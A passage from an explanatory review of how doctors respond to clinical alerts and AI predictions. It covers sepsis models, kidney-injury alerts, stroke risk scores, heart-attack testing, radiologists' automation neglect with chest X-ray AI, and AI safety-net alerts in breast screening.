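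By these counts only 12% of the alerted hospitalisations involved sepsis, so a doctor who ignored every alert would have been right 88% of the time. Ignoring them all would still be unsafe, because a missed case of sepsis is far worse than an unnecessary blood test. But clinicians had given antibiotics in time anyway in most of the cases the model caught, so the alerts could have sped up treatment for at most 183 patients, or one for every 38 hospitalisations with an alert.

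Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model* reported Epic's objection that the researchers had set the threshold too low, which would be expected to produce more false positives. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would then have missed more than the 67% of sepsis cases it already missed. The two sides also defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers argued that Epic's definition, which used only billing codes, was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

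Changing the threshold can't fix a model that does a poor job of separating patients with sepsis from those without it. The area under the curve, or AUC, measures how well a model separates them. It is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The Michigan researchers found an AUC of 0.63. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that results elsewhere ranged from 0.47 to 0.83.

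Some of the better results may have come from scoring the model too late. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors* (2024) describes a study of 77,000 hospitalised adults. The model looked accurate when the researchers included scores calculated after patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis, but by then clinicians already suspected it, so a doctor who ignored an alert would have lost nothing. The commentary on algorithms that fail patients gives the model's success rate as 87% over the whole stay and 53% before a clinician had ordered a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood.

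According to the same commentary, staff at a large health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023. This could reflect alert fatigue, but it could also be a sensible response to alerts that are usually late or wrong.

Epic released a second version in November 2022. The first version was a regression model that used the same weights in every hospital. The second combines many decision trees, and each hospital trains it on its own patients, using a newer definition of sepsis that requires organ damage. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. This was a clear improvement, but the model still had a low positive predictive value and produced a heavy burden of alerts.

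A model can rank patients well by risk and still give mostly false alarms, because sepsis is uncommon. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and a model flags 80% of them and 15% of the rest. It gives 40 correct warnings and about 143 false ones, so only 22% of its warnings are right. The second version also uses records of the medicines staff have given, so some of its accuracy may still come from clinicians already suspecting sepsis.

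### A randomised trial of sepsis screening

Trials that randomly assign whether clinicians see an alert avoid the confounding in the TREWS comparison. The largest sepsis trial here, *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2024), tested a qSOFA alert on 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals between October 2019 and July 2021. In this stepped-wedge trial, every ward began without the alert, and groups of five wards switched it on at intervals in random order. The software ran silently on wards that hadn't yet switched the alert on, so the researchers knew which patients there would have triggered it.

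On the wards with visible alerts, the software notified the nurse and the physician. The hospitals had trained staff to acknowledge the alert, assess the patient and consider treatment. Among 60,055 patients, the adjusted risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with screening (relative risk 0.85, 95% confidence interval 0.77 to 0.93).

The unadjusted death rates, however, showed no benefit. Critical Care Reviews, a website that summarises trials, gives 937 deaths among 29,442 screened patients (3.2%) and 961 among 30,613 unscreened patients (3.1%). Some adjustment was necessary because wards switched the alert on over time and the pandemic changed who was in hospital. On admission, 11.8% of the screened patients had a COVID-19 diagnosis, against 5.2% of the unscreened, and more of them had weakened immune systems. The screened patients were therefore probably at higher risk,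 so similar crude death rates could conceal a real benefit. The estimated size of that benefit depends entirely on how well the statistical model accounted for these changes.

*Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality. Well, not really*, a physician's article in Sensible Medicine, argues that the result shouldn't change hospital practice. It objects that any benefit is tiny in absolute terms and that the trial counted only deaths in hospital, not those after discharge. The first objection is weaker than it looks, because most ward patients never develop sepsis, so even a very effective sepsis alert could prevent only a small share of all ward deaths.

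A stronger reason for doubt is that clinicians gave only modest extra treatment after the alerts, according to figures from Critical Care Reviews. A 15% reduction would mean about 140 fewer deaths in the screened group. If an alert can help only a patient who triggers it, those deaths must have been prevented among the 4,299 patients who triggered one, or about three for every 100.

| Among patients who triggered an alert | Visible alert | Silent alert |
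|---|---|---|
| Physician acknowledged it | 72.3% | 12.7% |
| Lactate test within 12 hours | 14.2% | 10.3% |
| Intravenous fluids within 12 hours | 14.4% | 6.8% |
| New antibiotics during ward stay | 80.8% | 72.2% |

For every 100 patients with an alert, about eight more received fluids within 12 hours, nine more started new antibiotics, and four more were tested for lactate, which builds up when tissues lack oxygen. It would be surprising if so few extra treatments prevented three deaths. Nurses may also have watched the flagged patients more closely, and the training may have helped patients who never triggered an alert. Still, the true benefit was probably smaller than 15%.

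Acknowledgement was also a poor sign that a physician had acted on an alert. Physicians acknowledged the alert for nearly three-quarters of the flagged patients, but only about one in seven had a lactate test within 12 hours. Some may have already had one, and others may not have needed one. Physicians also appear to have acknowledged some alerts on the silent wards, perhaps because patients moved between wards. That would have made the two groups more alike and the measured effect smaller.

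Screened patients were less likely to need drugs to support their blood pressure, but more likely to start dialysis or a similar treatment for kidney failure, to have a cardiac emergency call, and to catch *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection that often follows antibiotics. Some of this may also come from the change in patients during the pandemic. If the alerts caused these differences, following more alerts would have added harm as well as benefit.

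Other randomised studies leave the effect on deaths uncertain. Ein Alshaeba, Marhoffer and Holleck (2025), in *The Effect of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis on Mortality*, pooled seven studies of 3,409 sepsis patients, all published before the Saudi trial. The odds of death were 16% lower with a warning system, but the confidence interval ran from 40% lower to 18% higher. In the four studies that measured time to antibiotics, patients with a warning system received them only about five minutes sooner on average. The effect on speed was larger in one trial in Thailand. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reports that 68% of sepsis patients there received antibiotics within an hour when clinicians had a machine-learning alert, compared with about 60% under usual care.

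### Trials of kidney-injury alerts

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function. Software can detect it from a rise in creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood. Because doctors define the condition largely by that rise, the software's alerts are usually accurate. Unlike sepsis, most kidney injury has no single urgent treatment. Doctors stop drugs that harm the kidneys, manage fluids and look for the cause.

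The nephrologist Perry Wilson and his colleagues ran the first randomised trial at the University of Pennsylvania. They alerted the clinicians and pharmacists of 1,201 patients and gave 1,192 others usual care. The odds ratio for death was 1.16, with a confidence interval of 0.81 to 1.68. *A narrative review of the impact of interventions in acute kidney injury* reports that the alerts did not change how clinicians managed the condition, so the trial can't show what would have happened if clinicians had acted on them.

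Wilson and colleagues (2021) then ran a larger trial with 6,030 patients in six hospitals, reported in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*. When a clinician opened the record of a patient in the alert group, a pop-up showed that the patient had a kidney injury and offered relevant orders. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients in the alert group and 20.9% in the usual-care group had died, started dialysis or had their kidney injury worsen. The relative risk was 1.02 (0.93 to 1.13), so the alerts made no detectable difference to these outcomes overall, though they increased some recommended kidney care.

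In the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 8.6% under usual care (p = 0.003). These hospitals had only 765 of the patients, so the difference is about 27 deaths if the groups were equal in size. Small subgroups often produce extreme results by chance, and the researchers found no change in care that appeared to explain this one. The result is still a serious concern because the comparison was randomised. If the alerts did cause the extra deaths, perhaps by prompting unsuitable treatment, clinicians who ignored them were protecting their patients.

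The group's next trial gave clinicians a more specific suggestion. Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues (2023), in *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*, studied 5,060 patients with kidney injury who were taking one of three kinds of drug that might be making it worse. Within a day, clinicians stopped at least one of these drugs for 61.1% of patients in the alert group and 55.9% in the usual-care group, so most clinicians who stopped a drug would evidently have done so without the alert. Patients died, needed dialysis or had worsening kidney injury in 23.1% of cases in the alert group and 25.3% in the usual-care group, a difference that could be due to chance (relative risk 0.92, 0.83 to 1.01).

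Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, combined 13 studies of 41,837 patients. Alerts were not associated with lower mortality, although fewer patients' injuries got worse and more patients received dialysis. Some hospitals that combined alerts with a checklist of treatments have had better results. At one of them, a South American teaching hospital, deaths fell after the change. *Impact of an Electronic Alert in Combination with a Care Bundle* notes that this may be partly because more patients in the later group had stayed at the mildest stage of kidney injury.

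### How much of the TREWS gap is a cost of ignoring alerts

Delayed antibiotics could explain just over a third of the 3.3-point gap in death rates in the TREWS study. Henry and colleagues found that, after adjustment, prompt confirmation was associated with a first antibiotic order 1.85 hours earlier. If each hour of delay raises mortality by 4%, a delay of 1.85 hours raises it by about 7.5%. Removing that delay would lower the death rate in the slower group from 17.6% to about 16.4%, a reduction of 1.2 percentage points.

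The other two points could reflect further benefits of a prompt response, such as earlier fluids and closer monitoring, or differences between the patients. The 1.2 points may also be too high, because the 4% figure comes from comparing patients treated sooner with patients treated later, who may also have differed in other ways. Some of the doctors who confirmed an alert promptly would have ordered antibiotics just as early without it, so ignoring the alert did not cause all of the 1.85-hour difference.

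The five-minute gain in the combined trials is much smaller than 1.85 hours, but the two figures measure different things. The trials estimate the effect of having an alert system, including on patients whose doctors ignored it, while the TREWS comparison concerns patients whose doctors responded. If doctors in those trials had acted on only half of the alerts, and the rest had no effect, the gain for each alert they acted on would be about ten minutes. At 4% an hour, ten minutes would lower a death rate of 17.6% by only about 0.1 percentage points. TREWS may be better than the systems in those trials, but no trial has randomly assigned clinicians to use it or do without it.

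I cautiously estimate that ignoring correct TREWS alerts caused between zero and about 12 deaths per 1,000 patients with sepsis whose alerts went unconfirmed for three hours. The figure would be 33 if slow responses caused the whole adjusted difference in mortality. The true number could be higher than 12 if prompt confirmation also led clinicians to give other effective treatments earlier, but the existing trials don't establish that it did.

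## Stroke and heart-attack risk scores that doctors did not follow

The TREWS comparison could not separate the benefit of a prompt response from differences between patients. The evidence on stroke prevention in atrial fibrillation is firmer, because randomised trials have measured how much the treatment helps. Economists have used those trials to estimate how many more strokes doctors would prevent by following a simple risk score.

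In atrial fibrillation, the upper chambers of the heart beat irregularly. Blood can pool there and form a clot, which may travel to the brain and cause a stroke. *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines* (Abaluck, Agha and colleagues, 2022) cites research putting the risk of stroke at 5% a year without treatment. Anticoagulants such as warfarin, which make blood clot less easily, lower that risk by 68% on average but more than double the risk of major bleeding, so doctors must decide whose risk of stroke is high enough to justify the drug.

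The CHADS2 score, named for the initials of five risk factors, helps with that decision. The last column below shows the scoring for an invented 78-year-old man with high blood pressure and diabetes.

| Risk factor | Points | This patient |
|---|---|---|
| Congestive heart failure | 1 | 0 |
| Hypertension (high blood pressure) | 1 | 1 |
| Age 75 or older | 1 | 1 |
| Diabetes | 1 | 1 |
| Stroke or "mini-stroke" in the past | 2 | 0 |
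| Total | | 3 |

US guidelines published in 2006 and 2008 recommended an anticoagulant for anyone with 2 points or more, so this man should get one. A 70-year-old with high blood pressure and no other risk factors would score 1, and the guidelines left that choice to the doctor. The score does not include the risk of bleeding or what the patient wants.

### Knowing the score and following it

Abaluck and colleagues studied 113,270 patients newly diagnosed with atrial fibrillation in the US Veterans Health Administration from 2002 to 2013. To find out when each of the 5,752 doctors started using the score, they searched the doctors' notes for "chads" and counted a doctor as aware from the first mention. They found no mentions in the first two years, before the score had spread, so false matches must be rare. But the search misses doctors who knew the score and never wrote it down.

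Before doctors first mentioned the score, they prescribed anticoagulants to about half of their patients, almost regardless of the patients' scores. Afterwards, prescribing fell by 4.9 percentage points for patients who scored 0 or 1. It rose by only 1.6 percentage points for patients who scored 2 or more, which could be due to chance. Doctors who had mentioned the score still departed from the guideline in more than 40% of cases.

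Not all of those departures were overrides, since a doctor who hadn't calculated a patient's score had no advice to reject. By 2013 nearly 70% of doctors had mentioned the score at least once, but it appeared in the notes of only 17% of patients. A doctor who calculated it for one patient in 2009 may not have done so for the next.

### How many strokes stricter adherence would prevent

The veterans' records were a poor guide to how much harm doctors caused by departing from the risk scores, because treated and untreated patients differed in ways that affect stroke risk and the records often failed to distinguish old strokes from new ones. When the researchers audited one hospital, they found that 40% of the patients coded as having a current stroke had only a past one.

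Abaluck and colleagues therefore estimated the drug's effect from eight older trials that had randomly assigned 4,720 patients to an anticoagulant or a comparison group. They trained a machine-learning model to predict how much the drug would lower each patient's risk of stroke over a year, based on facts such as age, blood pressure and medical history. They tested the model by training it on seven trials and predicting the results of the eighth, leaving out each trial in turn. Patients did differ in how much they benefited, but only by about half as much as the model predicted, so they scaled its predictions down.

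The researchers applied the scaled predictions to the veterans and estimated that the drug would reduce stroke risk by 3 percentage points for a patient at the 10th percentile of predicted benefit and by 6 points for one at the 90th. CHADS2 accounted for about half of this variation. The trials did not reliably show who was more likely to bleed, so the researchers assumed that the drug raised everyone's risk of bleeding by about 1.8 points.

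They then simulated different ways of choosing whom to treat. The table gives their results per 10,000 patients over one year.

| Who gets the drug | Share treated | Strokes prevented | Bleeds caused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients the doctors actually chose | 49.8% | 202 | 93 |
| The same number, chosen at random | 49.8% | 204 | 93 |
| Doctors' choices if all were aware of CHADS2 | 50.6% | 207 | 94 |
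| The same number, highest CHADS2 scores first | 49.8% | 231 | 93 |
| The same number, largest predicted benefit first | 49.8% | 247 | 93 |
| Everyone | 100% | 409 | 187 |

By this estimate, the doctors did no better than if they had chosen patients at random. Compared with the doctors' choices, giving the same number of prescriptions to the patients with the highest CHADS2 scores would have prevented 29 more strokes per 10,000 patients (an increase of 14%), and choosing by predicted benefit would have prevented 45 more (22%). Across all the patients in the study, that is about 330 and 510 more strokes prevented in the year after diagnosis.

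The paper's headline figure is 22%, but only the 14% can reflect harm from departing from the guideline. Preventing the additional 16 strokes per 10,000 patients included in the 22% would have required a rule that the researchers built years later.

Lack of awareness explains little of the remaining 29 strokes. If every doctor had known about CHADS2, they would have prevented five more strokes, about three of them just by treating more patients. That leaves about two strokes due to not knowing the guideline and 27 due to not following it, including cases where a doctor knew of the score but never calculated it. The simulation holds the number of prescriptions fixed, whereas the guideline recommends the drug for everyone with 2 points or more.

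*Mastering the Art of Cookbook Medicine* (Abaluck, Agha and colleagues, 2020), the first version of the study, had a much larger headline figure of 47% more strokes prevented. That figure came from ranking patients by strokes prevented per bleed caused, which depended on differences in bleeding risk that the researchers could not confirm in the later version. Ranking by stroke benefit alone gave 38% in 2020 and 22% in 2022. The CHADS2 figure, which is the one that matters for overrides, hardly changed, from 13% to 14%.

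### Whether doctors departed for the right patients

A doctor who withholds warfarin from a patient with 3 points may have a good reason. If doctors generally had good reasons for such decisions, the patients they chose to treat should have benefited more than the model predicted.

Abaluck and colleagues tested this by identifying the kinds of patient the veterans' doctors tended to treat, then checking whether the drug had helped those kinds of patient more in the trials. They found no sign that it had, but the test was imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval includes an extra 1.7-point reduction in stroke risk for patients whom doctors were 10 percentage points more likely to treat. The average benefit was about 4 points, so doctors could have had considerable useful judgment that the test failed to detect.

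The researchers also checked whether doctors withheld the drug for reasons the trials had not recorded, including falls, fractures, liver disease, alcohol abuse and earlier bleeding. These explained very little about who received a prescription. Doctors did avoid treating frail patients, but that wasn't the main problem. If doctors had kept their treatment rates the same at each level of predicted mortality and chosen patients better within each level, they could still have prevented 19% more strokes per bleed.

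So, as far as the records show, doctors were no more likely to depart from the scores when patients stood to benefit less from treatment. They may have acted out of habit or on facts that nobody wrote down. If they used such facts well, the simulation underestimates how many strokes their actual decisions prevented.

### Bleeding risk and patients' wishes

The weakest part of the estimate is the assumption that everyone has the same added risk of bleeding. Only about 3% of the trial patients (roughly 140 people) bled, too few to show who was most at risk. Three of the eight trials also randomised only patients the investigators considered eligible for an anticoagulant, so the patients doctors worry about most were probably scarce. If warfarin lowered a patient's risk of stroke by 4 percentage points but raised the risk of bleeding by 5.4, three times the average increase, a doctor could reasonably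 withhold it.

Doctors also overestimate this danger. Abaluck and colleagues cite a survey in which physicians' estimates of how often warfarin causes bleeding in the brain were more than ten times too high. They suggest that doctors may worry more about a bleed after prescribing the drug than about a stroke after withholding it.

Some patients don't want warfarin. It requires regular blood tests, and they may fear a bleed more than a stroke. When a well-informed patient refuses, the doctor is right to depart from the score, even if a stroke follows. But refusals seem too rare to explain why half the patients went untreated. In one study from the 1990s, 93% of patients who were offered warfarin accepted it, although doctors may not have offered it to those they expected to refuse.

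### Trials of alerts for untreated patients

The veterans study can't show whether a doctor had the recommendation in mind when deciding. Trials of on-screen alerts come closer, because the alert shows the doctor the recommendation. Gregory Piazza and his colleagues ran two of these trials at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, both using CHA2DS2-VASc, a later version of the score that weights age differently and adds blood vessel disease.

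The first trial, AF-ALERT, enrolled 458 hospital patients who had at least 1 point and no prescription for an anticoagulant. Whether an alert appeared depended on the patient's attending physician. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Alert-Based Computerized Decision Support for Hospitalized Patients With AF Not Prescribed Anticoagulation* (2020), doctors completing the admission orders got a message about the patient's stroke risk and the missing prescription. They could open a list of anticoagulants to order, read the guidelines, or continue without an anticoagulant after giving a reason. They continued without one 63.7% of the time and opened the list 35.4% of the time.

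The second trial enrolled 798 clinic patients with at least 2 points. The table compares the two.

| | Hospital, alert | Hospital, no alert | Clinic, alert | Clinic, no alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 248 | 210 | 395 | 403 |
| Prescribed during the stay, or within 48 hours of the visit | 25.8% | 9.5% | 15.4% | 7.7% |
| Prescribed at 90 days | 27.7% | 17.1% | 17.2% | 9.9% |
| Stroke or related event within 90 days | 0% | 2.4% | 0% | 0.8% |
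| Any major cardiovascular event within 90 days | 11.3% | 21.9% | 2.8% | 2.5% |

The alerts clearly increased prescribing in both trials, but most patients were still not prescribed the drug. Many of their doctors may have had reasons not to prescribe it, since the trials enrolled only patients whose doctors had not already done so.

In the hospital trial, the alert also appeared to halve the rate of major events, which included deaths, heart attacks and strokes, but the anticoagulants can't plausibly account for that. At 90 days, about 26 more patients in the alert group had a prescription than expected from the control group's rates, and about 26 fewer had had a major event. To explain the difference, nearly every extra prescription would have had to prevent a major event within three months. By Abaluck and colleagues' estimates, treating 26 patients for a year would prevent about one stroke.

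Much of the gap came from heart attacks, which 8.6% of the control group had, compared with 1.2% of the alert group. The bleeding figures are also odd. Counting bleeds along with major events raises the totals to 14.5% with the alert and 28.1% without it, so 3.2% of the alert group and 6.2% of the control group had a bleed but no major event, even though more of the alert group were taking a drug that causes bleeding. The most likely explanation is that the control patients were sicker from the start, which can easily happen when a trial assigns patients by doctor. In the clinic trial, the alert made no clear difference to major events, but that trial was probably too small to detect one.

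Doctors in the hospital trial who gave a reason for continuing without an anticoagulant cited a high risk of bleeding 77% of the time. A later analysis found that the patients they considered high-risk had the same median score on HAS-BLED, a checklist of risk factors for bleeding, as the other patients in the alert group. The two groups also bled about equally often, but only about 12% of the supposedly high-risk patients were taking an anticoagulant by 90 days, compared with over 40% of the others (calculated from the trial's figures). The similar scores and bleeding rates seem to suggest that the doctors misjudged the risk, but the doctors may have been partly right, because the patients they considered high-risk bled as often even though far fewer of them were taking the drug.

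Other trials found smaller effects. *Interventions to improve adherence to clinical practice guidelines when treating cardiovascular disease* summarises a 781-patient trial of pop-up recommendations in Dutch general practice. Doctors followed the guideline for 55% of patients with the pop-ups and 50% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. *Decision Support Intervention and Anticoagulation for Emergency Department Atrial Fibrillation* tested decision support in 13 US emergency departments, as part of a broader programme for physicians. The share of eligible patients who started an anticoagulant rose from 63% to 68%, which could also be due to chance. Use of the decision support was only 27%, so doctors may often have left the advice unread rather than rejected it.

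### Heart-attack tests and a model that doctors never saw

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, studied a similar decision in emergency medicine, whether to test a patient for a heart attack. Mullainathan (2021), in *Human and Machine Intelligence in Medicine*, explains that the choice is hard because chest pain, nausea and trouble breathing have many causes, and the easy tests, such as an electrocardiogram, are often inconclusive. A doctor who remains unsure can order a stress test, which examines the heart under exertion, or catheterisation, in which a specialist threads a thin tube into the heart's arteries. Missing a heart attack is dangerous because 10–20% are fatal and treatment roughly halves the deaths and lasting damage.

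The researchers trained a model to predict, from some of the information the doctor had, whether one of these further tests would be positive. They compared its predictions with the doctors' decisions and found that doctors tested some patients who were predictably at low risk, without benefit, and failed to test others who were predictably at high risk.

Over-testing is easier to establish than under-testing, because tested patients have a result and untested patients don't, a problem known as selective labels. The researchers therefore looked at what later happened to untested patients, and found that those at high risk went on to suffer serious harm, including death. That doesn't prove a test would have helped, since a doctor may leave a patient untested because he is too frail for surgery. So the researchers also used a natural experiment. Doctors test more patients on some emergency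 shifts than on others, and which shift a patient arrives on is largely a matter of luck. Comparing shifts confirmed both over-testing and under-testing.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer suggest that doctors use too simple a model of risk and give too much weight to obvious symptoms such as chest pain. If so, cutting tests across the board would be the wrong remedy. Suppose a hospital tests 50 patients with a 1% chance of a blocked artery and 50 with a 20% chance, but leaves another 50 with a 15% chance untested. It will find about 10 or 11 blockages. If it moves the first 50 tests to the untested group, it will find 17 or 18. Obermeyer and Mullainathan (2023), in *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, propose such a change, combined with less testing overall.

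These doctors never saw the model's predictions, so they could not have overridden them. The results therefore estimate what a hospital could gain by building such a model and acting on it. Showing doctors the predictions might achieve only part of that gain, since the doctors in AF-ALERT declined nearly two-thirds of the prompts they saw.

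## Radiologists who were shown an AI reading

Researchers can measure how radiologists use an AI's reading, because a stored scan doesn't change and the same radiologist can judge it once with the AI's reading and once without.

### The chest X-ray experiment

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues report the most detailed experiment of this kind in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first released in 2023). They recruited 227 professional radiologists, mostly through companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals, and gave them chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. For each possible abnormality, the radiologist used a slider to give the probability that it was present, and then said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up.

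Every radiologist saw the patient's X-ray. Depending on the condition, they also saw the AI's predicted probabilities, the patient's history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), both or neither. Most radiologists read 60 cases, 15 in each condition. Another 33 each read 60 cases in all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart so that they would forget the AI's predictions. A further 35 read 50 cases first without the AI and then with it.

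The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 model trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It did not use the patient's history. Before they began, the radiologists learned how it had performed in earlier tests and looked at 50 examples of its output. In a closing survey, only 16% of them said they thought it was inaccurate.

Many chest abnormalities have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the averaged opinion of five chest specialists. The specialists could be wrong, as in any expert review, but they assessed every scan regardless of what the radiologist decided, which avoids the problem of selective labels. The main results held when the researchers left out cases on which the specialists were almost evenly divided.

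On the two main abnormalities, the AI had an AUC of 0.85 and was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical combination of the AI's prediction and the radiologist's judgment had an AUC of 0.88, so the radiologists' judgments contained information that the AI's predictions lacked. Yet showing radiologists the AI's prediction did not improve their accuracy on average, while showing them the patient's history reduced their average error by 4.0%.

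Seeing the AI's prediction narrowed the average gap between the radiologists' probability and the AI's by 18.3%. It made them more accurate when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent and less accurate when the AI's probability was in the middle of the range, and these effects cancelled out.

### Comparing the radiologists with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule determines how much new evidence should change a probability. The arithmetic is easiest with odds, where a probability of 60% is 1.5 to 1. You multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is when the disease is present than when it is absent.

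To apply the rule, Agarwal and colleagues first took the probability a radiologist gave without the AI. They then estimated how often the specialists found the abnormality in scans with that combination of radiologist's judgment and AI prediction. This was the probability that an ideal user of the AI would have given. Finally, they compared it with the probability the same radiologist gave after seeing the AI's prediction, and fitted an equation to the differences:

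log(final odds) = *b* × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + *d* × log(radiologist's own odds)

For an ideal user, *b* and *d* would both equal 1, and the likelihood ratio would account for what the radiologist had already seen. In the best-fitting version, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88. The radiologists therefore gave the AI far too little weight, which the researchers call automation neglect. When a prediction should have multiplied the odds by 10, the radiologists multiplied them by about 1.8.

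The same version also assumes that radiologists treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own judgment. It isn't, because both come largely from the same X-ray. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a shadow on the X-ray and puts the probability at 60%, while the AI puts it at 30%. Since 30% is well above 10%, the AI's prediction on its own is evidence for the condition, with a likelihood ratio of about 3.9. Radiologists who treated it as independent and gave it full weight would raise their estimate to 85%.

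But the AI's reading was based on the same shadow. If the AI usually gives about 50% for scans that this radiologist puts at 60%, its 30% here is a reason for doubt. Perhaps only 45% of patients with this pair of readings have the condition, in which case the radiologist should lower the estimate from 60% to 45%. With the weights Agarwal and colleagues estimated, the radiologist raises it to 67%, and trusting the AI more would make this mistake worse.

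Underweighting alone can't explain why the AI made some readings less accurate. A radiologist who moves in the right direction but not far enough will still do at least as well as without the AI. To test for the second error, ignoring the overlap between the radiologist's judgment and the AI's, the researchers sorted the readings by how that mistake would affect someone who made it. The error in the table is the gap between the radiologist's probability and the specialists' verdict. This gap averaged 0.22. The bottom row is calculated from the others.

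| Effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of readings | Observed change in error with AI | Change for an ideal user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the right way, not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| Moves the right way, perhaps too far | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| Moves the wrong way | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 |
| All readings | 100% | +0.002 | −0.077 |

Ideal use of the AI would have reduced the average error by about a third, but the radiologists got none of that reduction. A third probably overstates what they lost by misusing the AI, because the statistical model that stands in for the ideal user also corrects mistakes in the radiologists' own probabilities, including some unrelated to the AI. The researchers also hadn't registered this part of the analysis in advance, although they had registered the experiment.

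Agarwal and colleagues conclude that hospitals should usually give a case either to the AI or to a radiologist working without it. When the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, it did better alone than the radiologists did with its help. When the AI was uncertain, the radiologists did better than it did. Even if a missed diagnosis were extremely harmful, the best policy in their simulation for one of the two abnormalities involved a radiologist in only 51% of cases. In most of those cases, the radiologist would not see the AI's prediction.

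### Later evidence on radiologists and AI

Much of the later work on how radiologists weigh AI predictions relies on the same data, though they might use a newer AI differently. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) compares the radiologists' answers with its own experiment on how people respond to AI recommendations, and notes automation neglect in both. Agarwal and colleagues also cite Martin (2026), *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, for the finding that radiologists gained more from the AI if they judged their own accuracy realistically. Experience did not reliably predict who gained.

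A study of ordinary hospital work suggests that radiologists reject less of an AI's advice as they get used to it. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. Some rejected half of the flags, while others accepted nearly all of them.

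The fall could mean that radiologists learned when the AI was right, or that they stopped checking. Patient mortality did not change after the hospitals introduced the AI, so there is no sign that the early rejections caused many deaths. But deaths from missed clots may be too rare to show up in overall mortality, and each radiologist's monthly workload nearly doubled over the same period.

### The safety net in German breast screening

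A breast cancer that radiologists miss at screening may keep growing until the woman finds a lump or comes back for her next appointment. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently. If either found something suspicious, they met with a senior colleague to decide whether to recall her for more tests.

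In this study, PRAIM, radiologists could read each examination in their usual software or in a viewer with an AI system. For 260,739 women, at least one of the two radiologists used the AI viewer. When the AI rated an examination as highly suspicious, the viewer withheld that rating until the radiologist had given a reading. If the radiologist called the examination normal, an alert marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to look again. This feature, which the researchers call the safety net, also records the radiologist's decision before and after the advice.

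| Step | Examinations |
|---|---|
| AI rated the examination highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Radiologist had read it as normal and saw the alert | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Screening site recalled the woman | 541 |
| Doctors diagnosed breast cancer | 204 |

Radiologists accepted 48% of the alerts they saw, and 19% of the accepted alerts led to a cancer diagnosis. Of the women recalled after an accepted alert, 38% had cancer, compared with about 15% of those recalled in the group without AI.

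Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. This is a little too strong, because the other radiologist may have flagged some of the same examinations. But 204 cancers is 0.8 per 1,000 women, which is close to the difference between the groups. After adjustment, radiologists found 1.0 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group than in the group without AI (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 1.7).

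That difference depends heavily on the adjustment, since the unadjusted difference was only about 0.5 per 1,000. Some radiologists used the AI viewer for examinations that the AI had tagged as normal and switched to their usual software for the rest, so they never saw some of the safety-net alerts. Of the 204 cancers, 61 were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts that do not always become dangerous.

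Nobody yet knows how many cancers were in the 1,156 examinations where radiologists refused the alert. If cancer was as common in those examinations as in the ones where they accepted it, there would be about 219. The true number is probably well below that, because radiologists presumably accepted the alerts that looked most convincing on a second look. The researchers plan to check these women's records after two to three years. Until then, it is unclear whether the refusals were an important loss or mostly good judgment.

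PRAIM also shows disagreement in the other direction, with 8,032 examinations in the AI group going to a consensus meeting although the AI had tagged them as normal. The sites recalled 1,905 of these women and found 20 cancers. If every tag had been final, 1,885 women would have avoided an unnecessary recall and 20 cancers would have gone undetected at screening. Not all of the referrals to consensus were overrides, since some of the radiologists who raised concerns were using their usual software and may not have known about the tag.

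### Dismissed flags in other screening programmes

ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of 54,991 women, used AI as an additional reader alongside two radiologists, who then discussed the flagged mammograms and decided whom to recall. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that they recalled 4.6% of women flagged only by the AI, compared with 14.2% of those flagged only by one radiologist. Yet 22% of the women recalled after an AI flag had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those recalled after a radiologist's flag. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports a similar difference for invasive cancers alone, 13% compared with 3.07%.

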